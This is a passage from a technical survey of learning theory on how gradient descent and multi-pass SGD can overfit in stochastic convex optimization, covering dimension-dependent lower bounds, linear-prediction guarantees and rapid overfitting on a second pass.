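Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, reduced the dimension to order $n^2$ for the standard tuning, $T = n$ and $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. They replaced the masked length with Feldman's problem, which needs far fewer dimensions. Its candidate bad directions are not quite perpendicular, so successive steps towards different ones interfere. To avoid this, they used many separate copies of the problem and added a loss term that makes descent take a single step in each copy. Their losses are also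 differentiable, so the failure does not depend on an unlucky choice of slope at a kink. The gradients still change too abruptly for the smooth theory to apply.

Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, brought the dimension down to order $n$. For $T$ up to about $d^3$, the excess risk can be at least of order

$$\min\left\{\frac dn,\,1\right\}\cdot\min\left\{\eta\sqrt T,\,1\right\}.$$

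The cube comes from a change to the maximum function. In the original, descent can lower each coordinate only once, so it has none left to lower after $d$ steps. Livni adds terms that compare pairs of coordinates, which let descent build a staircase by moving one coordinate by $\eta$ and passing that displacement from coordinate to coordinate. A staircase with $d$ levels takes about $d^3/6$ moves and has length about $\eta\sqrt{d^3/3}$, so the total displacement stays of order $\eta\sqrt T$ for much longer.

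With the usual step size, gradient descent has an excess risk of order $d/n + 1/\sqrt n$ in the worst case. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that every minimiser of the training loss does at least this well, up to logarithms, so gradient descent with this step size is no better in the worst case than picking the worst minimiser. For 1,000 dimensions and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, gradient descent needs about 10,000 examples and SGD needs 100.

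The constants in these theorems are small. The excess risk guaranteed by the overfitting term is at most $1/48$ in Amir and colleagues' theorem and at most about $1/139{,}000$ in Livni's, for losses with slopes of up to 4. SGD's guarantee for such losses falls below $1/139{,}000$ only with some 300 billion examples. The theorems establish how the error scales, and the true constants are quite possibly much larger, but the bounds do not predict the error on a data set of ordinary size.

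### Linear predictions are safe

The picture changes when each loss depends on the parameters only through a single score, as in logistic regression or support vector machines. Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022), in *Thinking Outside the Ball*, prove that plain gradient descent, without a penalty or projections, then has an excess risk of at most order

$$\frac{\eta T}{n} + \frac{\eta\sqrt T}{\sqrt n} + \eta + \frac{1}{\eta T}$$

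up to logarithms, for 1-Lipschitz losses and features of length at most 1. The harmful term is now divided by $\sqrt n$. With $n$ steps of size $1/\sqrt n$, every term is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the number of steps for an error of $\epsilon$ drops from $1/\epsilon^4$ to $1/\epsilon^2$.

The iterates are no more stable than before. Like Yao and colleagues' analysis of early stopping, the proof compares gradient descent with a hypothetical descent on the population loss, whose path does not depend on the sample. For any convex Lipschitz loss, linear or not, the two paths stay within a distance of order

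$$\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n} + \eta\sqrt t$$

after $t$ steps, up to logarithms. Under the usual tuning, the output therefore lies in a ball of roughly constant radius around a point fixed in advance. For linear predictions, training and population loss differ by at most order $1/\sqrt n$ throughout such a ball, and it makes no difference where in the ball descent ends up. For general convex losses the ball can contain points that overfit, as in the masked-length problem.

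The guarantee depends on where the ball is centred. Amir, Livni and Srebro show that an argument based on a ball around the origin would guarantee an error of $\epsilon$ only with about $1/\epsilon^4$ examples. The usual explanation, that the parameter vectors are short, is the closest to the ridge penalty, but it therefore gives the weaker guarantee even here. The l2 penalty is also less sensitive to inexact optimisation in this setting. According to Amir, Koren and Livni, earlier work showed that for linear models the test error of an approximate regularised solution grows in proportion to the remaining training gap, not to its square root.

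### A second pass of SGD

SGD's guarantee covers only the first pass, but in practice almost everyone makes several. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that with step size $1/\sqrt n$, which is optimal for one pass, a second pass can raise the excess risk from order $1/\sqrt n$ to order 1.

Their problem combines Feldman's function with a version of the staircase. During the first pass SGD barely moves from zero, but its tiny movements encode the examples it has used, so by the end of the pass the iterate encodes the entire training set, as a full-batch iterate does after one step. The slopes of the loss can then depend on the training set, and in the second pass they lead SGD step by step to one of the bad minimisers of Feldman's function. This works for any order of the examples in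 each pass, in a number of dimensions proportional to $n$. When SGD draws examples with replacement, the same happens after about $n\ln n$ steps, by which time it has probably drawn every example.

From the end of the second pass onwards, up to $n$ passes, the worst-case excess risk is of order

$$\eta\sqrt T + \frac{1}{\eta T},$$

the same as for gradient descent. Smaller steps help, but slowly. With 10,000 examples and two passes, the best step size gives an error of about 0.08, ignoring constants, against 0.01 after one pass. Getting back to 0.01 takes about 10,000 passes. On these problems one should either stop after the first pass or be prepared to make thousands more.

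On other problems, extra passes reduce the error. Kale and colleagues give an example, though it allows the loss on individual data points to be non-convex. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether rapid overfitting can occur with smooth losses or with linear predictions of bounded length, which together cover much of what people fit with convex losses. They also do not know how the error grows during the second pass.

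Schliserman and colleagues show that one-pass SGD, with the step size that is best for new data, can leave the *training* loss a constant above its minimum. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove the same in only slightly more than $n$ dimensions. The l2-regularised solution with $\lambda = 2/\sqrt n$ always has a training loss within $1/\sqrt n$ of the minimum. Since the losses are Lipschitz, the SGD and l2-regularised solutions must in these cases be at least a constant distance apart, however large $n$ is, even though both have an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$.
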